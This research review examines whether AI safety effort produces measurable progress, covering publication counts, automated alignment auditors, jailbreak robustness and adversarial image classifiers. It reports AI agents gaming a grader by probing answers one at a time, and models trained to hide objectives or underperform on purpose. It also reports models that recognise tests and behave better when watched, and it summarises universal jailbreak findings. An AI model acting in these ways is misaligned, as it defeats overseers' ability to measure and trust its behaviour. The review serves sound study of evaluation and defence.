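A check must also remain reliable when effort goes into passing it. In the coding version of Wen and colleagues' problem, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which gave the right answers without solving the problem of learning from a weak teacher. Others found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to exploit, but they predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new ones.

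## Alignment evaluation and the share of research that goes to safety

Safety's share of published AI research ranges from about 2% to 12%, depending on which papers people count. In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted about 30,000 AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022. These made up about 2% of AI research, although the yearly number of safety articles had roughly quadrupled. ETO's 2025 update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, but the share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole was growing too.

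The share of safety papers is higher at the leading machine-learning conferences and has risen much faster there. In a 2026 classification of the 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Their number rose from 9 to 999, doubling about once a year, even though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. In ETO's first count, the number of safety papers doubled about every two and a half years.

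ETO reports a smaller share of safety research than the conference classification does, even though it defines safety more broadly. ETO counts work on fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning as safety research. The conference classification puts fairness, truthfulness and reliability in other categories, and limits "safety" to risks from advanced AI and to misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The difference in shares must therefore come mostly from the venues and years covered. ETO compares safety articles with AI research in any academic venue, while the conferences are a small and selective part of the field. ETO's 2% figure also stops in 2023, just before the steepest rise at the conferences.

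Search terms also affect what safety research appears to be about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They kept 383 papers and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system resisting correction. They left out online forums and most preprints, where researchers often discuss such behaviour first.

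Counts of company research vary just as much. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that about 12% of generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities (1,178 of 9,439) were on safety and reliability. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used a narrower definition and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years. None was mainly about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.

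Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* classified the same three companies' publications by title and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate Alignment Science Blog, where the company publishes much of its evaluation work. Another noted that companies publish little of the research that improves their best models, so safety's share of a company's publications can be much larger than its share of the company's research.

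Very little of this work is clearly about alignment evaluation. The conference classification has no category for it. The closest are "scheming and deception", with 34 papers since 2019, and "model organisms" (AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result), with 5. These two categories make up under 2% of the 2,328 safety papers, though some evaluation work is probably in larger categories such as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The total number of safety papers is therefore a poor measure of the effort that goes into evaluation.

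The growth in papers is also a poor guide to the effect of safety funding. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 safety papers in 2026 whose text was available. Most of the new authors seem to have come from the wider field, perhaps because language models had become important enough that their safety interested researchers generally.

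### What it means for an evaluation to improve

An alignment evaluation improves when it finds real faults more often, raises fewer false alarms, costs less or covers more kinds of behaviour. A model's higher score on a safety test is a separate matter, because the developer may have trained a better model while the test stayed the same, or the test may have stopped detecting the remaining faults.

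Researchers can measure how often an evaluation finds faults only if they know which faults exist. They therefore plant them. Two rates matter:

detection rate = faulty models flagged / faulty models tested

false-alarm rate = sound models flagged / sound models tested

Suppose one model in 20 is faulty, and an evaluation flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, it will flag 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30% of the flagged models are faulty. If researchers cut the false-alarm rate to 2%, that figure rises to 68%, even though the evaluation still flags only 40 faulty models. A field could make this kind of progress for years without changing its detection rate.

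### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores improve whenever models become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This combination captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

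They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues arranged every measure so that a higher score meant a safer model. The table gives a selection of their results.

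| Safety measure | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
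| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed general capability. QuALITY, for example, appears in safety research because people use it to study how humans might supervise AI systems stronger than themselves, but scores on it depend mostly on how well models read. Scores on such a benchmark would probably have risen as models became more capable, even if nobody had worked on safety, so we can't use their rise to judge whether safety needs its own investment.

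The other benchmarks can help answer that question. Larger and more capable models did not do better on the bias tests, and did worse on sycophancy. If scores on these benchmarks improve, the cause is probably something other than general progress, and researchers can look for it in work aimed at those problems. The biosecurity result is a special case because the benchmark penalises knowledge, and more capable models have more of it. The result provides little evidence about how hard that knowledge is to remove.

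The choice of metric can decide which group a safety property belongs to. Calibration, for example, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two quantities together:

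Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))]

Here c is the confidence the model states, p(c) is how often it is right at that confidence, E is the average over its answers, and lower scores are better. The first term measures calibration. The second gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, while an equally well-calibrated model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09. Someone who tracked calibration by the Brier score would therefore see steady progress as models learned more facts, even if their calibration did not improve.

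Ren and colleagues' correlations are an imperfect test of spillover. With only 26 models, any correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so the bias tests may have a moderate link to capability that the sample was too small to detect. A high correlation may also partly reflect targeted safety work, since the companies that build the most capable models can afford more safety training. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

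Two different kinds of evidence suggest that sycophancy is hard to reduce. It got worse as models became more capable in Ren and colleagues' sample, and AI agents reduced it the least in the experiment on ten alignment failures.

### From question sets to automated auditors

Early alignment evaluations were mostly fixed lists of questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each written to lead a model to repeat a popular falsehood. Such lists are cheap to run and easy to compare, but they cover only the failures their writers thought of. They also can't show how often an evaluator would find a fault nobody had described in advance.

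Auditing exercises test whether investigators can find a fault deliberately planted in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. Taylor and colleagues ran a second exercise that year with models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Investigators who could only converse with the models, without inspecting their internal workings, failed to identify them.

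Human auditing exercises are slow and cannot be repeated with the same people once they know the answer, so researchers at Anthropic built AI agents to carry out audits. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a later auditing system, reports that Anthropic used such agents to test Claude Opus 4 before releasing it.

Petri, which Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues released as a free tool in October 2025, is probably the most widely used automated auditor. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation to explore. One language model, the auditor, turns this into a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. In the first trial, 111 seeds drew several kinds of misbehaviour from 14 leading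 models.

Petri reduced the work of building alignment evaluations and broadened their coverage. As Fronsdal and colleagues explain, people who build an evaluation by hand have to set up an environment, write test cases, read the transcripts and devise a way of scoring them. Petri automates much of this, so testing a new idea may take only a paragraph of instructions. A second version added 70 seed instructions, bringing the total to 181. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* reports that the company has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

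None of this measures how many faults Petri misses. Petri's results also depend on the judgment of the models that run it. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so misbehaviour that this model tends to overlook could go undetected at both stages.

### How often auditors find planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure detection on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of one open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russian interests when it discussed policy, and another praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses about what was wrong, succeeding if any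 was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each version with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool gave the tested model pieces of raw text to continue outside the usual conversation format, where the model was more likely to reveal what it had learned in training. A second language model wrote a varied set of these texts. When the agent had to write them itself, the technique brought no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

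Tools that inspected or altered the model's internal activity generally helped less, and some lowered the agent's success rate. One tool, which pushed the tested model towards honesty, reduced it to 22.3%. Models steered this way often confessed to misbehaviour they had never learned, and the agent followed these false leads. Access to Petri's summaries reduced the success rate to 30.9%. With Petri, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without it. But the agent relied on the summaries and explored less on its own, and it found an unusual concern for animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without Petri.

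The same agent, with the same limits on its effort, did much better on some models than on others. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on 40,000 fictional documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained with documents and the weaker secrecy method, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained with demonstrations and the stronger method.

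This is good evidence that detection differs in difficulty, because the training method was fixed before the audits began. Sheshadri and colleagues separately measured how often the models confessed when questioned, and the results support the same conclusion. Models with the stronger secrecy training confessed less, and models trained on documents confessed more than those trained on demonstrations.

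Better tools also achieved less where detection was hard. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent do worse. Researcher attention may explain some of this, since Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools using only models with the weaker secrecy training. But some of those models had learned from demonstrations, and even on these the gains were modest.

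These detection rates probably overstate how often the agent would find faults that nobody planted. Narrow training of this kind tends to leave clear traces inside a model, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The scoring also did not penalize false alarms. Every model had a planted fault, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. However, Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest investigator available when the benchmark appeared, and current models may do much better.

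### More research or better models

No published study relates spending, staff or the number of safety papers to the quality of alignment evaluation, and there is no series of detection rates over time. The 2025 exercise had four human teams audit one model, while AuditBench had one AI agent audit 56, so the lower detection rate in AuditBench (35.5%, compared with three in four) doesn't mean that auditing got worse.

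The timing fits both researcher attention and task difficulty as explanations. Safety's share of conference papers rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, and automated auditors appeared in 2025, so extra researchers may have produced them after a short delay. But an auditor such as Petri has to sustain a long, believable conversation, simulate the output of software and judge subtle misconduct. Earlier language models would have done this badly no matter how many people had worked on the auditor.

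Some evidence suggests that targeted work mattered. Petri came out of MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which train and support new safety researchers, and several of the people who built AuditBench belonged to the same programmes. AuditBench also kept the investigator fixed while changing the investigator's tools, so the rise from 35.5% to 58.0% came from better tools designed for auditing.

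No one has yet measured how much better models contribute, though the experiment would be simple. Since the 56 models are public, researchers could run investigators from several generations on them, with and without the new tools. Any gain from a newer investigator with the old tools would be spillover from general progress. If newer investigators also made better use of the new tools, the two effects would overlap, much as the effects of different innovations did in making language models more efficient.

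More work on an auditor does not always improve it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material to try to make its tests more effective. In some cases, access to a real codebase made the auditor draw out less of the behaviour it was looking for. Transcripts of the tested model's earlier conduct did not convincingly help. The results also varied with the experimental conditions, so researchers who tried only one set-up could easily mistake a lucky result for progress.

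### Models that recognise tests

A more capable AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so an alignment evaluation that worked on last year's models can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Most computing tasks do not have this problem. The photographs in ImageNet, for example, stay the same when a classifier improves.

A simple calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m when it believes a situation is real, recognises a share a of the tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The rate of misbehaviour that evaluators observe is then

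observed rate = m(1 − a)

If m stays at 10% while a rises from 20% to 60%, the observed rate falls from 8% to 4%. The model will look twice as safe, although it behaves no better in real use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) was largely an attempt to deal with this problem. A new program checked each of the auditor's moves and sent it back for a rewrite if it looked unrealistic. The developers also revised the seeds by hand, adding details such as specific names and places. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested. The median reduction was 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the program alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone.

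This was progress in evaluation, but it had a limit that more effort may not remove. The developers could remove implausible users and inconsistent software, but not every clue, because a test of whether a model will abuse its authority has to give it unusual authority. Making the opportunities for misconduct less obvious also led some models to miss them, so the tests elicited less of the unrequested, high-impact action they were designed to find.

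The scores in the same release are hard to interpret for this reason. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Better training probably explains part of the improvement, since these models rarely helped with requests that earlier ones had often fulfilled. But recent Claude models also said much more often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they were being tested, so their scores may overstate how well they behave outside tests. Anthropic measured only explicit statements of this kind and had no firm evidence about suspicion that went unstated.

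Researchers have since tried to make tests realistic by basing them on real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the tested model continue real coding sessions taken from public records. It also describes several related approaches from 2026. One replays a real session and adds a single request that bears on alignment. Another, called Gram, has the auditor observe the model instead of putting it under pressure. So many attempts in one year suggest that attention to the problem is growing and that earlier solutions were not good enough.

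### Interpretability changes course

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might reveal a suspicion or an aim that a model never states. It is also the most popular branch of safety research at the three conferences, with 657 papers since 2019. If attention were enough to drive progress, interpretability should have advanced further than most of the field.

Two leading interpretability teams no longer prioritise their most ambitious goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. Since December 2026, the team has officially favoured work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic already uses such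 tools to monitor models in production, though not as its main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on that decision, is Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests.

Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites a growing need for practical tools as a reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Evaluators who rely on what models write may therefore miss more. The team might have changed course for this reason even if its original project had been going well.

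Some researchers also think the original project looked harder than it was. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata challenges the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That belief led much of the field to study networks indirectly, by training a second model to separate the concepts. Cammarata attributes the evidence for this belief to weak tools and to design flaws in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied the problem. Those researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in that layer.

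*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extends this claim to language models. It reports that individual neurons are active only occasionally, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can predict when they will fire. If this holds up, progress was slow for years partly because many researchers shared a mistaken assumption, and adding more people who shared it would have helped little.

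Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and a network whose neurons are easy to describe may still be hard to audit. On AuditBench, the tool that used a second model to separate concepts helped little overall, even when it pointed to the right subject. For example, it pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool based on individual neurons would have to help investigators form the right hypothesis as well as give them clearer evidence.

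## Robustness to attack and safeguards against misuse

Safeguards are technical measures that keep people from misusing an AI model, for example to get help with a biological weapon. Their strength is easier to measure than the quality of an alignment evaluation, because testers can attack a safeguard and record how long it takes to break. The best-defended models have become much harder to attack, apparently because their developers invested in defences. The robustness of image classifiers to attack has improved far more slowly, despite more than a decade of research.

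### Safeguards against biological misuse

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models with their developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

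AISI does not name the models or their developers, so some of this 40-fold rise may be a difference between companies rather than an improvement over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work at AISI, Davies (2025) said that his team took about 30 minutes to defeat some companies' latest models and about five hours to defeat those of others.

A comparison within a single model avoids this problem, because the developer and the model's general ability stay the same. Davies reported that one model withstood attacks for about five hours when the requests concerned biological misuse, but only about ten minutes when they concerned other kinds of harm. He attributed the 30-fold difference to the company's decision to concentrate its defences on a few kinds of misuse.

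Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against. AISI points out that a company can block a category of requests more strictly if few people have a legitimate reason to make them. Suppose a company is willing to refuse one legitimate request in 1,000. If 1% of legitimate requests resemble the dangerous ones, it can refuse 10% of those. If 20% resemble them, as might happen with computer security, it can refuse only 0.5%. A filter in the second case has to be far more precise to provide the same protection, so equal investment would probably achieve less.

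General progress in AI seems to explain little of the improvement in robustness. AISI and Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to attack AI agents, and compared how well each model resisted with its score on PhD-level science questions. The science score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), a correlation of about 0.31. Ren and colleagues found a much stronger correlation with capability for around half of their safety benchmarks.

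AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into them. It has worked closely enough with several developers to be a good judge, but it doesn't publish what any of them spent. The weak correlation between model capability and safeguard strength is evidence that safeguards don't improve just because models become more capable, but it doesn't by itself show how much protection an extra million dollars would buy.

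Expert hours are also a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. His team kept improving its attacks, so a later model that took as long to defeat as an earlier one would have had stronger safeguards. A successful attack may also pose little danger, because the testers measured whether the model complied, and its answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

### The same attacks on four models

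In 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested four leading models with the same set of attacks. It built a toolkit that combined known types of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or computer security.

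*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of defeating a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 could be defeated in every area for $58, and in computer security alone for $24. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

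Task difficulty cannot easily explain this gap, since all four companies had to stop the same attacks in the same areas. FAR.AI adds that other companies already use defences against every type of attack that succeeded. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, but it gives no spending figures either.

The results for computer security are particularly informative because the field has many legitimate uses. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in both computer security and biology, which suggests that strong safeguards are possible outside the narrow category that AISI found best defended in 2025. But a company can make a model safer by having it refuse more requests, and the leaderboard's costs do not measure how many legitimate users are refused.

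FAR.AI's test also favours companies that have prepared for known attacks. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), treats the test as a minimum standard that a model can pass without being secure. For some models, an expert who adapted the attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the basic toolkit did.

New attacks can also weaken an unchanged safeguard. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do work that took an expert seven hours, the safeguard provides less protection than the earlier measurement suggested. Davies had already warned that attackers had answered every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and that his field was "a long way from cracking it".

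### Models that anyone can download

Investment has achieved much less for open-weight models. Users can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what users do or fix weaknesses after release. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

One promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on models that work with proteins. Filtering weakened the dangerous abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore the dangerous ones. Undoing the filtering often takes much more computing power than undoing other safeguards, so the method still makes misuse harder.

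Open-weight models are harder to safeguard than closed ones, regardless of the pace of past progress. The defender of a closed model controls the computer it runs on and can add new protections every day. The developer of an open-weight model must anticipate everything a user might do to it, including changing the model itself. Even a company that spent the same amount on both would have fewer defences available for the open-weight model.

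### Image classifiers under attack

In 2013, researchers showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Safety research makes up only a small share of AI papers, but this problem attracted many researchers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts hundreds of models defended against such attacks over the past decade. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered photographs as well as ordinary ones.

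The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. An attacker may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. For n test images, robust accuracy is

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed change δ]

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, f is the classifier, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single allowed change that fools the classifier is enough to count the image as a failure. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers report how many images survive a set of strong attacks. A better attack can therefore lower the figure later.

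Researchers often overestimated their own defences for this reason. To compare defences fairly, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested them all with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack had already lowered almost all of the robustness figures reported in the original publications. Four published defences on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of less than 1.4%.

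The table shows the most robust model from each year on the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The number of models counts the leaderboard's entries by year of publication. The last column gives the best accuracy any ordinary classifier had reached on unaltered photographs, according to Bunzel.

| Year | Models listed | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier so far |
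|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 44.04% | 87.14% | – |
| 2019 | 18 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 99.37% |
| 2020 | 25 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 99.50% |
| 2021 | 23 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 99.50% |
| 2022 | 17 | 65.79% | 91.58% | 99.50% |
| 2023 | 4 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 99.50% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 0 | – | – | – |

Defences clearly improved. An ordinary classifier on the leaderboard correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered photographs but none of the altered ones, while the best defended model correctly classifies almost three-quarters of the altered ones. But roughly halving the failure rate, from 56% to 26%, took six years, even though ordinary classifiers had nearly solved the task for unaltered photographs by 2019.

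The defences also make classifiers less accurate on unaltered photographs. The most robust model misclassifies 6.3% of them, more than 12 times the rate of the best ordinary classifier. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared all the defended CIFAR-10 models with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points.

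Progress did not closely follow the number of defences. The 40 models from 2021 and 2022 raised the record by 0.7 points, while the 14 models from the next two years raised it by 7.2. The later record-holders trained on tens or hundreds of millions of artificial photographs, made by image generators that other researchers had developed for other purposes. Much of the improvement therefore came from advances in image generation, combined with more computing power.

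The lack of entries since 2024 is harder to interpret. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the field has turned from image classifiers to language models, so the record may have stopped rising because fewer people were trying to beat it. Developers may also have built better defences without submitting them. The evidence that the task is difficult comes from the slow progress while the field was busy, not from the lack of entries afterwards.

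### What more computing power could achieve

Defended classifiers might have improved slowly because researchers used too little computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this by training networks of eight sizes on artificial datasets of different sizes and quality. One of the equations they fitted was

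L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

This resembles Ho and colleagues' equation for language models, but L is now the error under attack, D is the number of training images, and both B′ and the irreducible error E′ depend on how closely the artificial photographs resemble real ones.

The equation helped Bartoldson and colleagues train more efficiently than earlier researchers, who had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the same training budget as an earlier record-holder, the team raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%, using a network less than a third the size. A much larger training run then reached the current record of 73.71%. About two-thirds of the total gain thus came with additional computation, and the rest came from using the same amount better.

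They forecast that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even if the artificial photographs were perfect. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their record-holding model took a little over 10²¹, so the gap is up to a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If the efficiency of robust training doubled every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, closing that gap through better methods alone would take 20 years.

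Part of the apparent difficulty, however, comes from the test. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 altered photographs that their best model had misclassified, and often could not identify them either. Some no longer showed a clear object, and others looked like an object from the wrong class. The team judged 727 of the photographs invalid. Excluding these raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

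If people could correctly identify every photograph that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit for machines. This agreement is suggestive, but three researchers are a small sample. The attacks were designed to fool the model rather than people, so the comparison does not show how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them. The forecast also extends a fitted curve far beyond the largest training run. A new kind of defence could follow a different curve, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues call for better methods rather than just larger models.

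Even so, CIFAR-10 is strong evidence that some tasks are hard for reasons other than neglect. It has an agreed goal, a small dataset and an automatic test, which are among the conditions Wei expects to make a task easy for AI to learn. Tests before AutoAttack were often too weak to measure real robustness, which may have misdirected some early work. But the record rose by less than eight points in the four years after AutoAttack provided a reliable test.

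### Harder problems with language models

Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, according to Rando and colleagues. The 2026 conference version of their paper is subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that researchers have moved on from a simple problem they never solved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on a photograph succeeds if the model mislabels it and the change stays within a set limit. An attack on a language model has no such limit, since the user can write anything, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Without a precise description of what an attacker can do, researchers can't prove that a defence will work. Thorough testing is also difficult, because when Rando and colleagues wrote, human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did.

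Evaluation is also less reliable for language models. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters answers with a similar judge can get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge make the same mistakes. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat an earlier test. As a result, published scores may not show whether security has improved.

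Rando and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the problems may look harder only because researchers now study realistic attacks instead of a simplified version. Another is that preventing a particular harmful answer might be easier than classifying photographs, because a model never needs to give that answer, whereas a classifier must recognise every cat. They reply that people can express dangerous information in many ways or obtain it through a series of harmless-looking questions.

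Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. AISI's results fit this distinction. Its testers took far longer to break some models, but found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

### Raising the cost of an attack

The two bodies of evidence are compatible partly because they measure different things. Expert hours and dollars measure the resources an attack requires, while robust accuracy measures how often any allowed attack succeeds. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat instead of ten minutes has improved about 40-fold by the first measure, but not at all by a worst-case measure, because the attack still succeeds.

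Companies can raise the cost by combining defences. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 review, describes the main ones as filtering the training data, training the model further, monitoring its use and controlling who has access. If an attempt gets past each of k independent layers with probability p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected number of attempts before one succeeds is

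1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)

With three layers that each let through one attempt in ten, an attacker would need about 1,000 attempts. A fourth such layer raises this to 10,000. No single layer has to be perfect, and a user who makes thousands of attempts is easier to notice and ban. However, adding imperfect layers never reduces the chance of success to zero, and the calculation fails if the layers share a weakness, since one attack may then get past all of them.

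An image classifier on RobustBench must label every photograph, even a suspicious one, and its developer cannot monitor the attacker or repair the model during the test. A company that protects a closed model against biological misuse can refuse requests, monitor users and repair the model, and it only has to make attacks too difficult for most people. More investment can achieve this even if nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable under every possible attack.

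Attention is difficult to compare between the two cases. Image robustness has had many more years of published research, but companies may have spent more money on safeguards in one year than academics spent on image defences in ten. CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, also attracts little commercial investment, so more money might have produced faster progress on it. However, the forecast by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the money would have had to fund new ideas rather than larger training runs.

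## Anomaly detection

Slow progress in anomaly detection could mean that too few people work on it, that the task is hard, or that the tests are too poor to show improvement. The third explanation has unusually strong support for time series, where researchers have studied the tests most closely, but it doesn't fit every branch of the field.

The branches of anomaly detection search different kinds of data. Some researchers look for faults in time series, such as readings from a spacecraft or a web server, and others look for odd rows in tables. Factory inspection looks for defects in photographs of products. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual activity inside a neural network and bears most directly on AI safety.

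Most of these branches seem to attract plenty of researchers. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) described an "explosion of interest" in time series over the previous five years, with papers each year at virtually every major conference on databases, data mining and machine learning. *ADBench* (2022) compares 30 algorithms for tabular data, and *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) implements more than 30 methods for unfamiliar inputs. Noisy data and outliers were also the largest group when Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted safety papers by risk. These figures don't measure how much attention has grown, so they can't be used to calculate the returns to research effort.

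### Flawed tests for time series

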